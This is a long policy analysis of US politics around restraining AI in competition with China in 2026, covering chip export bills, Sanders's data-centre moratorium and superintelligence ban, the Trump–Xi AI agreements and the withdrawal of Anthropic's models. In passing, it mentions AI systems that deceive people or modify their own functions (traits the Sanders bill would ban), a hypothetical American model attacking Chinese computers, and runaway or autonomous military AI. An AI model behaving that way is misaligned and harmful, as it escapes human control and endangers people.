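The version of the Chip Security Act that Mast's committee passed would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include software, hardware and periodic visits to the customer's site, and would give it up to a year to impose them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal training, quotes this version and objects that a smuggler could move chips before a visit that comes at a predictable time, and that a year is a long time in AI. The first objection is serious only if officials choose visits and announce them in advance, which the text would allow but not require.

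The MATCH Act concerns the machines that Chinese factories need to make chips. The main foreign suppliers are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the bill would give their governments 150 days to bring their controls into line with American ones. An earlier draft would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it so that ASML and others could do so with American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, so a Dutch company that took no part in the argument over Huang would bear part of the cost of Washington's change of mind.

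Warren, who supports all three, summed them up as no chips for China, no equipment to make them and a tag on every chip that leaves the country. AsiaOne reports that some Chinese companies were already trying to rent Nvidia computing outside China before the vote, because they feared the affair would lead Washington to restrict remote access.

### Who paid, and why so late

Huang lost his job for 11 days, and Lutnick may still lose his. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Trump, who made the decisions, has lost some control over his party and may lose part of his discretion over exports. The Constitution already bars him from running again, and voters had little chance to punish his party. The House committee says Huang had 27 days to prepare for his interview,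 so it must have requested the interview on 4 November, the day after the midterm elections.

The concession also does not explain all of this backlash. The affair concerned a suspected spy and smuggled chips, not the sales Trump had licensed, and senators might have been just as angry if he had never approved any H200 sales. They criticized the legal sales partly because those were easy to attack and partly because many of them had always disliked the policy. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". That complaint would have made sense a year earlier, and Republicans had made it about Biden.

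The opposition therefore already existed, but it was inactive until an event prompted it to act. Political Wire's *The Nvidia Scandal Is Emboldening China Hawks* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s judgement that the affair had "awakened Republican hawks and emboldened Democrats". The affair cannot have created the demand for the bills, because lawmakers had already started putting three of them into the defence bill in July. It probably affected the last stage of the negotiations, where Nvidia and the White House had blocked the GAIN AI Act in 2025. With the company's chief executive under questioning, few Republicans wanted to be seen doing Nvidia a favour. This comparison rests on only two defence bills, a year apart, and other things had also changed, including an election.

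The Soviet brigade in Cuba had a similar effect on SALT II in 1979. In both cases, an event outside the president's control raised the political cost of a policy already under way. This pattern is more worrying than steady opposition for a president considering AI restraint, because months without criticism can look like consent, but a laboratory accident or a spy's arrest could end them within a week.

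### Why the sales told Beijing little

Because the political backlash came late, it was also nearly useless as a costly signal. When Trump licensed the H20 and then the H200, he could expect some angry letters and a legislative fight he was likely to win. A president might have accepted that because he wanted better relations with China, because he wanted only the government's 15% or 25% share of the sales, or because he liked Jensen Huang. This is the ambiguity Yoder describes, and here the government had stated its commercial interest as a percentage.

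The trouble of November 2026 could not change this, because Trump had not foreseen it when he approved the sales. He did then defend Huang even though it visibly hurt him politically, but that showed how much he values Nvidia, whose shares he and his family have owned and whose chips he considers vital to staying ahead of China. Fighting his own party to protect such a company gave China no evidence of goodwill.

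The value of a concession to Beijing also depends on how long it will last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of H200 imports is worth 10 to China, and that Trump approves them with three years left in office. If Trump alone could change the policy and was certain to keep it, the approval would be worth 30. If there is an even chance that Congress will end the sales after the first year, the approval is worth 10 plus half of the remaining 20, or 20 in total. The risk that Congress will act lowers the value by a third, and Beijing should be willing to give correspondingly less in return.

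How much Congress could take back depends on what China has received. Congress cannot recover chips already delivered, and the tracking rules would apply only to later exports. Chipmaking machines are more vulnerable because they need maintenance, which Washington could refuse to permit under the MATCH Act. Rented computing is the easiest to take away, since a data centre owner in another country can close a customer's account the same day. A Chinese planner who expects Congress to act should therefore buy chips early and use rented ones only for work that can stop at short notice.

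A hostile Congress can sometimes help a president negotiate. Clare's argument about doves who face a hawkish opposition suggests that Trump could tell Xi to make a deal now, before Congress bans Blackwell sales. This works while the outcome in Congress is in doubt and the president still has something to withhold. Once the ban is law, he could not offer Blackwell sales until about June 2028, seven months before he leaves office. He could veto the defence bill, as he did in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto even though he had more allies on the Banking Committee then.

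## Sanders's call for AI cooperation with China and a ban on superintelligence

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed slowing American AI and keeping American computing equipment away from countries without safeguards of their own. This was nearly the reverse of Donald Trump's approach, which let China buy American chips but refused to slow American AI. Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats and has run for president twice, is one of the clearest examples of a dove in American politics. A single senator cannot make a concession to China, but the reaction to Sanders gives some idea of what a president would face for proposing AI restraint.

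### A moratorium with an export ban attached

On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, announced a bill to stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. According to Gizmodo, these include government approval of AI systems before release, protection against higher electricity prices and policies to prevent job losses. The halt would be unilateral, since the bill would not restrict China. Sanders did not offer it as a gesture to Beijing, and much of the bill concerns American workers and household costs, but opponents still attacked it as a gift to China. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the moratorium "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, according to Fox News.

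The bill's answer to Warner is a ban on exports of AI computing infrastructure to any country without similar safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) described the ban as a way to stop a global race. China would probably fail that test, so Sanders was tougher than Trump on chip exports. This did little to protect him from the charge of softness, and Beijing would have trouble seeing a slowdown as a sign of goodwill when it came with a chip embargo.

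### The Capitol panel

On the evening of 29 April, Sanders hosted a 75-minute discussion of whether AI threatens human survival. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) names the four speakers. Two were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two joined by video from China: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

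All four agreed that the best-known warnings were not exaggerated, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Krueger thought laboratories could build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at every task, within five years. Zeng argued that it may be mathematically impossible to prove any AI completely safe, so developers can only make it as safe as possible before going further.

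The two Chinese guests' proposals were much milder than these warnings. In the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue calls the idea of an AI race between the two countries inaccurate. He suggests that the countries find "safe zones" for cooperation despite their rivalry, such as joint work on safety standards and technical protocols. Zeng wanted measures that engineers could carry out, because he thought there had been enough statements of agreement. These proposals would not have required Washington to give up any computing power, only to agree to talk, which is the smallest kind of AI concession.

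### The backlash

Much of the criticism came before the panel began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders in an online post for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

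Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, went further in an interview that was on Fox Business, according to Particle News. The liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026) quotes him calling Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security", saying that Sanders "embraces Chinese communism", and bringing up Sanders's visit to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

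Fox News reported that Sanders was "drawing scrutiny for cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". It quoted Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, who accused Sanders of wanting to give China "a seat at the table" when America decides how to handle AI. In an interview on Fox, Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the panel "crazy" given China's record of espionage. The *Washington Post* ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Another *Post* editorial called one of his proposals his "worst idea yet". Sanders replied, according to Common Dreams, that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics.

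The Townhall column *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* made the bluntest charge of weakness, accusing Sanders of waving "the flag of AI surrender". The two people its title calls "czars" had not left China.

The critics were right that the guests had ties to the Chinese government. The science ministry backs Xue's committee, and he helps shape the rules he was describing. But the objection would rule out any Chinese expert with enough influence over AI policy to be worth talking to, because all of them would have such ties.

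Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Trump was due in Beijing within weeks. On 14 May, during that summit, Bessent himself said that the two governments were discussing AI guardrails, and that Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, had made a similar point in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, saying that Washington must negotiate "from a position of strength". As with the chip sales, the administration's hawkish record and party loyalty made it easier for Republicans to accept talks with China from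 Bessent after condemning Sanders for proposing them.

On 11 May, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to let scientists agree on "AI redlines" and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence, pointing out that Reagan and Gorbachev had managed to negotiate arms control (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). The comparison supports his case for talks but gives little reason to think he could lead them himself, since Reagan was a hawk who had spent years building up American weapons before he signed an arms control agreement.

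The attacks probably did Sanders little harm. He is 85, Vermont re-elected him to a six-year term in 2024, and opponents have called him a communist for most of his career. A first-term senator from a closely divided state would be more vulnerable to the same attacks and may have been deterred from taking a similar position. Responsible Statecraft described Sanders that spring as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the danger.

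### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on 23 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

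The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need its approval to deploy an advanced system. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would cover "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

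*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could apply to a product already on sale. The United States would then be giving up something it has, which is a larger sacrifice than promising not to build something later and easier for opponents to attack.

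The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the American pause would not depend on either. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry lets companies set safety limits by their own tolerance for risk. That is a good reason for binding rules, but not for the United States to adopt them before China does.

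Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher. It was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Some likely allies did not fully support it. Steinhauser praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards.

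### Would a pause hand China the lead?

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* argues that China would not reciprocate an American slowdown. It also argues that the country that leads in AI will write the rules for it, so a slowdown would cost the United States its influence over how others use the technology. Trump made a stronger claim at the United Nations on 22 September, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

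Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control. This is a strong argument for banning superintelligence but a weaker one for pausing earlier, because AI well short of superintelligence could still give a country better weapons and more productive industries. Supporters would also use export controls to slow China during an American pause, but how well that works depends on how badly Chinese developers need American hardware. They would use the pause to negotiate too, which depends on whether Beijing would sign anything while it was catching up.

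Suppose, with invented figures, that an American pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 8 percentage points and raise the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by 50 points. The pause is then worth it for anyone who thinks the catastrophe is more than about six times as bad as the Chinese lead (50 / 8). Most people who expect the catastrophe to mean extinction would agree that it is. But if Chinese laboratories would cause the same catastrophe a little later, the pause might cut the risk by only 1 point, and the catastrophe would have to be more than 50 times as bad to justify it. People who dislike Beijing equally can therefore disagree about a pause if they differ on how much safer the world would be if only America stopped.

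Some of the industry leaders whom Sanders's office cited in support of the moratorium had backed a slowdown on the condition that other countries join, which his bill does not require. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

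### What voters say about slowing down

Sanders told the April panel that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Few people would support anything described as uncontrolled, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would vote on a pause.

Polls with more neutral questions still find a majority worried about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, by Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders of the Associated Press, reports the AP-NORC poll of October 2026. An Economist/YouGov poll in May, covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), found slightly more concern. Neither question mentioned China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey that did mention China and made voters choose between stricter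 rules and the American lead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same question before and after people had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, US adults, published October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
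| Economist/YouGov, Americans, May 2026 | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Change Research, US voters, April 2026 | Forced choice: stricter rules even if the US may lose its lead, or not | Majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project, by mid-2024 | Should policy let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible? | 19% before the prompt about China, 33% after it |

The Change Research survey comes closest to the choice Sanders offers, and its results favored his position. But its wording is milder than his bill. Stricter rules might slow AI only a little, while the bill would stop the most advanced work altogether, and people can more easily accept a risk that America will lose its lead than a certainty. Fewer people would probably support halting work at American laboratories while Chinese ones continued.

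The prompt about China raised support for the fastest possible development by 14 points, so an opponent who kept mentioning China could probably sway some voters. Half of the respondents still preferred limits after the prompt. The poll is more than two years old, and people have since seen much more capable AI, which could have strengthened support for either speed or limits.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, the lowest share for any priority the Associated Press lists. A Quinnipiac poll that Sanders cited in his *Wall Street Journal* article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate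 AI and 65% opposed new data centres in their community. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) on nearly the same subject put opposition to data centres at only 49%.

Many Americans don't think the United States leads China in AI. In a June survey, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were unsure. In the Arctic experiments, Americans were warier of closing bases when Russia had more of them, so we would expect people who think China is ahead to oppose limits on American AI. Perhaps they don't because they see AI mainly as a threat to their jobs, and less as something like a military base.

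A 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters found them closer to Sanders than the network's coverage of him suggested. Fox reported in its headline that they ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

### The November 2026 midterms

Sanders wanted the midterm elections to be about AI, and said in September that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Many did, though mostly about data centres. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites a count that found candidates in at least 45 states mentioning AI on their websites. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat in a closely watched Senate race in Michigan, backed the superintelligence ban itself and called AI the most important issue of the election (Curi 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*), so he evidently did not expect the ban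 to ruin his chances.

Anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress on 3 November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

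These results may make the AI industry look weaker at the polls than it is. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI spending fight lost, including those backed by Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, so party probably mattered more than position on AI. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine defeats for industry-backed candidates in the first 12 competitive races decided. But that count includes candidates backed by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about $170 million of the $250 million, according to White's later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

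Money did not reliably help AI safety supporters either. In the Democratic primary for a New York House seat, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not have to choose between a supporter and an opponent of the issue.

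Nothing in these contests suggests that anyone lost a seat for supporting AI limits, and opposition to data centres probably won some votes. But this is weak evidence that voters would support a pause, because people can object to a data centre over their electricity bills and still want the country to build one somewhere else. Curi also found that the two networks' advertisements in nearly 50 races largely avoided AI, so voters heard little of the argument that China would keep developing AI, which a president who proposed a pause would face for months.

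### How far voters and critics disagree

The politicians and newspapers that attacked Sanders held views far from the public's on whether government should restrain AI at all. Elites were divided. Leaders of some AI companies also wanted a slowdown, and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon shared Sanders's alarm. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, saw so little partisan division over AI that he thought either party could gain by convincing voters it had the right approach.

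The disagreement over China is smaller. In the Pew survey, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, so opponents could reach many people by calling a concession surrender. A president who unilaterally paused American AI would start with support from people worried about its speed, but could lose some of it once opponents shifted the debate to China. If Friedman is right, the president could look weak even to voters who still agreed with the pause.

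Sanders drew accusations of communism and surrender for a video call that conceded nothing. A president who stopped American AI laboratories should expect the same accusations from people with more power to act on them, including senators of both parties who can block the necessary law.

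## The Trump–Xi AI agreements of 2026

Two weeks after Bernie Sanders's panel at the Capitol, Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing. The two leaders met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they agreed on slightly more each time. Nothing they agreed requires an American laboratory to slow down. Trump made the smallest kind of AI concession by talking and accepting some common rules. This was the AI concession most likely to be politically safe, because it was small, Trump had a reputation as a hawk, and his party controlled Congress.

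### What the two governments agreed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods, and new boards to manage trade and investment, but has no item on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the leaders also agreed to open talks on AI between their governments, and the meeting planned for September would be the first such dialogue under Trump's administration. The White House may have left AI out because it had little to announce, or because aircraft and farm goods were easier to defend at home. Stanford's DigiChina, in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

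The September terms are clearer because both governments published them. AI is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The countries would set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains the same two promises in nearly the same words but calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

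At earlier meetings in New York, officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but neither government's published AI terms promise early warning. If Washington discovered that an American model was attacking Chinese computers, it could use the new channel to tell Beijing, but the published terms would not require it to. Wu (2026), in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

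In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In a television interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

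| Summit | What the leaders agreed on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the two governments | Nearly everything |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who must report it |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions | What the guardrails are, what counts as major, and how either side would check |

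The agreements are not treaties, so the Senate did not have to ratify them. Trump never had to win hawks' votes by offering them something in return, the way Jimmy Carter did with Sam Nunn. A later president can also drop the terms without a vote. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

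Bessent described that understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that chose the target of a small drone strike on its own would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. Compliance with either rule would be hard to verify, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show whether an officer read a computer's recommendation before approving it.

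The understanding also had a precedent in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extended that principle to other major military operations. It applies only when an operation begins and does not cover the training, testing or release of models, so both countries can keep building systems capable of acting alone.

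### Who objected, and to what

The first resistance came from inside Trump's administration. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* reports that China hawks tried to weaken the case for closer ties with China before the May visit. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces, and the Treasury sanctioned refineries that bought Iranian oil. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

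Only the memo concerned AI, and its complaint was about theft, not guardrails. It did not prevent the talks but may have influenced their agenda. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be a leading topic alongside the risks of frontier models.

When Xi came to Washington, some Republican committee chairs were openly hostile. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised Trump against inviting Xi for such a lavish welcome, according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026), an Associated Press report. But Wicker also hoped that the two leaders would make some progress on trade and AI. John Moolenaar's House committee on China released a video calling Xi the world's biggest opponent of freedom.

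The critics had a more substantial concession to attack over Taiwan. After the May summit, the United States paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, and Trump called such sales a "very good negotiating chip". Mitch McConnell and three other Republican senators used Xi's visit to demand that the sales go ahead. The Heritage Foundation (2026) predicted that Beijing would try to prolong the pause.

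Democrats focused on trade, chips and human rights. In IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", referring to farm purchases and rare earths. Chuck Schumer and three colleagues warned that weaker chip controls could erase the American lead in AI. Jeff Merkley complained that Republicans had blocked a resolution condemning China's intimidation of critics abroad.

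Some senators wanted Trump to agree to more on AI safety. On 23 September, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators urged him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. In their letter, quoted in the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for standards for developing and testing frontier models, monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both sides complied. The published September terms contain no testing standards or verification. The outcome in Shenzhen two months later partly met the request on human control.

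These reactions show which issues politicians chose when they wanted to attack the visit, but not what critics thought of the incident channel, because most came before either government had published the September terms. Senators willing to embarrass Trump over a state dinner picked Taiwan, soybeans, chips and dissidents, and the ones who mentioned AI talks mostly wanted them to succeed. Even Steve Daines, a Republican who defended the summit, added that the United States must continue to lead in AI.

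Trump was under some pressure to do more about AI risk. In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) described him as heading for a fight with both industry leaders and Congress because he dismissed their concerns. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) pointed out that even Xi sounded more worried than Trump. Nincic's theory of opposites would predict such pressure on a hawkish president.

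### How Trump and Bessent presented the talks

Trump kept describing AI as a race that America was winning. In August he said the United States was "way ahead of number two", meaning China, according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). On 22 September, the day before Xi arrived, he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and compared warnings that it might kill people to a hoax, as Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. Three days later the White House announced a channel for handling AI accidents.

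The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Trump had rejected global rules, which his supporters associate with the UN, rather than deals between two leaders. He made the same distinction in Shenzhen, where he warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi had also insisted on human control at the White House in September, as Roll Call reported in *Amid surreal scenes, Trump flashes force and ‘friendship’ with China’s Xi* (2026). On military AI, Trump accepted a principle that Xi had publicly advocated, and Bessent listed it among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

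Trump also told the UN that "artificial" makes AI sound fake and that American documents would now use "super intelligence". That day a State Department official ordered staff who deal with international organisations to change every reference in their documents and positions, according to Lee (2026), in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. An executive order extended the change to the whole executive branch. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using the old name in December.

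Walker notes that Trump began pushing the new name amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, so he was probably thinking more of Americans than of Beijing. But the name makes the agreements harder to interpret. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for the hypothetical systems that Sanders wants to ban, and an incident channel limited to those systems would have no use yet. The White House evidently uses the word for all AI, which leaves American officials without a separate word for the kind of AI that would most need a treaty. In Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition.

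The White House claimed in September that Xi had agreed to use Trump's new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American supporters could hear that Xi had accepted the term, but Chinese readers never saw it because the Chinese text refers to "AI" throughout.

Bessent had the harder job in November, because he was describing a limit on American forces. He insisted that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Separating the two issues made it harder to accuse Trump of trading away the American advantage, as did the Commerce Department's tightening of chip curbs three days before the summit.

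This distinction holds only while human involvement creates little disadvantage. If an AI system can spot an incoming attack and respond in seconds, a commander who must approve the response may act more slowly than an opponent without such a rule. Human control then strongly affects competition, and each government would have a reason to break the rule when it mattered most. Bessent's distinction describes today's guardrails well, since they require little, but a president could not honestly use it to defend a pause in training.

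### What Beijing could believe

Because Trump suffered so little political damage at home from these talks, Beijing learned almost nothing from them about his intentions. A president who meant to race ahead could have signed the September and November terms as readily as one who wanted to slow down. As in the worked example at the start, political damage this small deters nobody from making the offer, so the offer doesn't change the rival's belief.

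The terms may still be useful. An incident channel works between governments that distrust each other, since neither wants to mistake a runaway program for a deliberate attack. Whatever Beijing thinks of Trump, it can believe that Washington will use the channel to avoid that mistake. The military promise is also believable, because generals in both countries presumably prefer to make decisions themselves. In both cases Beijing is relying on American self-interest. If faster weapons changed that interest, Beijing would lose this reason to believe the military promise.

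American claims to be ahead in AI gave Beijing further reason for doubt. In May Bessent had said that China wanted to talk because the United States was ahead, which implies that Washington, too, might talk only while it is ahead. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators believed instead that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls, which it had done by November.

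Each public thus heard that the other country had agreed to talk out of weakness. Such accounts make talks politically safer for both leaders but give neither public much reason to think the other side is sincere. Official commentary is an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders think, and some Chinese commentators were less suspicious. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) said the May summit had helped make the handling of AI more pragmatic.

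Trump's promise never to rein in AI could matter more later, because making it so publicly exposed him to an audience cost of the kind Fearon described. If he agreed to slow American AI, opponents could accuse him of breaking his word as well as of helping China. That risk would make such an offer more credible to Beijing than the promises of 2026 were, but it would also discourage Trump from making it. His occasional doubts about AI leave him a little room to change position. He told the UN that "we have to be careful", and on 4 December he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

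### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The administration did hold back leading American models in 2026, outside the summits. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

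The government imposed this visible restraint without asking China to do the same. It was not fully a concession, because Washington did not present it as a favour to Beijing or as part of a bargain. It was also much smaller than the halt Sanders proposed. The order took the models off the market for 19 days, but it did not end Anthropic's research, and other American companies could go on selling their models. If Chinese laboratories were six months behind, even a complete 19-day halt across the American industry would have let them close only about a tenth of the gap.

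The administration described its policy in terms of strength, much as Carter's officials had eventually described SALT II. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order presents it as a way to promote innovation, strengthen cyber defences and keep the United States the global leader in AI. Using export controls also helped, because they exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. A withdrawal under them therefore looks like a measure against rivals, even when Americans lose access as well.

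Critics could still have called the withdrawal a gift to China, as they had called Sanders's moratorium, because Washington had taken two of the best American models off the market while Chinese developers kept selling theirs. It is unclear how many people made this charge in June, or whether anyone prominent did, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that a hawk can restrain AI without being attacked.

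The withdrawal showed Beijing that the US government could use export controls to remove a leading American model from the market without a new law. Although this did not show any wish to reassure China, it is some evidence that an American president could enforce an AI agreement on private laboratories, at least for a few weeks.

### Sanders and Trump compared

About six weeks before the Anthropic order, Sanders held his panel with two Chinese experts, and leading Republicans denounced him for it. Trump later discussed AI with Xi at three summits, and his government withdrew two American models. A milder reaction to the withdrawal would fit the hawk's advantage, although withdrawing models is a different gesture from holding a panel.

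Sanders called for an industry-wide halt to new data centres, and later for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Trump's June order affected one company for less than three weeks. Someone who cared only about the American lead, and had no opinion of either man, could reasonably have objected to Sanders's proposals and accepted the order.

Trump and Sanders also held different offices. As president, Trump could claim to know things about a dangerous model that the public did not, and could reverse an order once the danger had passed, while Sanders could do neither. But critics had more reason to worry about what Trump did, because his restraint would take effect, while a senator's bill might never reach a vote.

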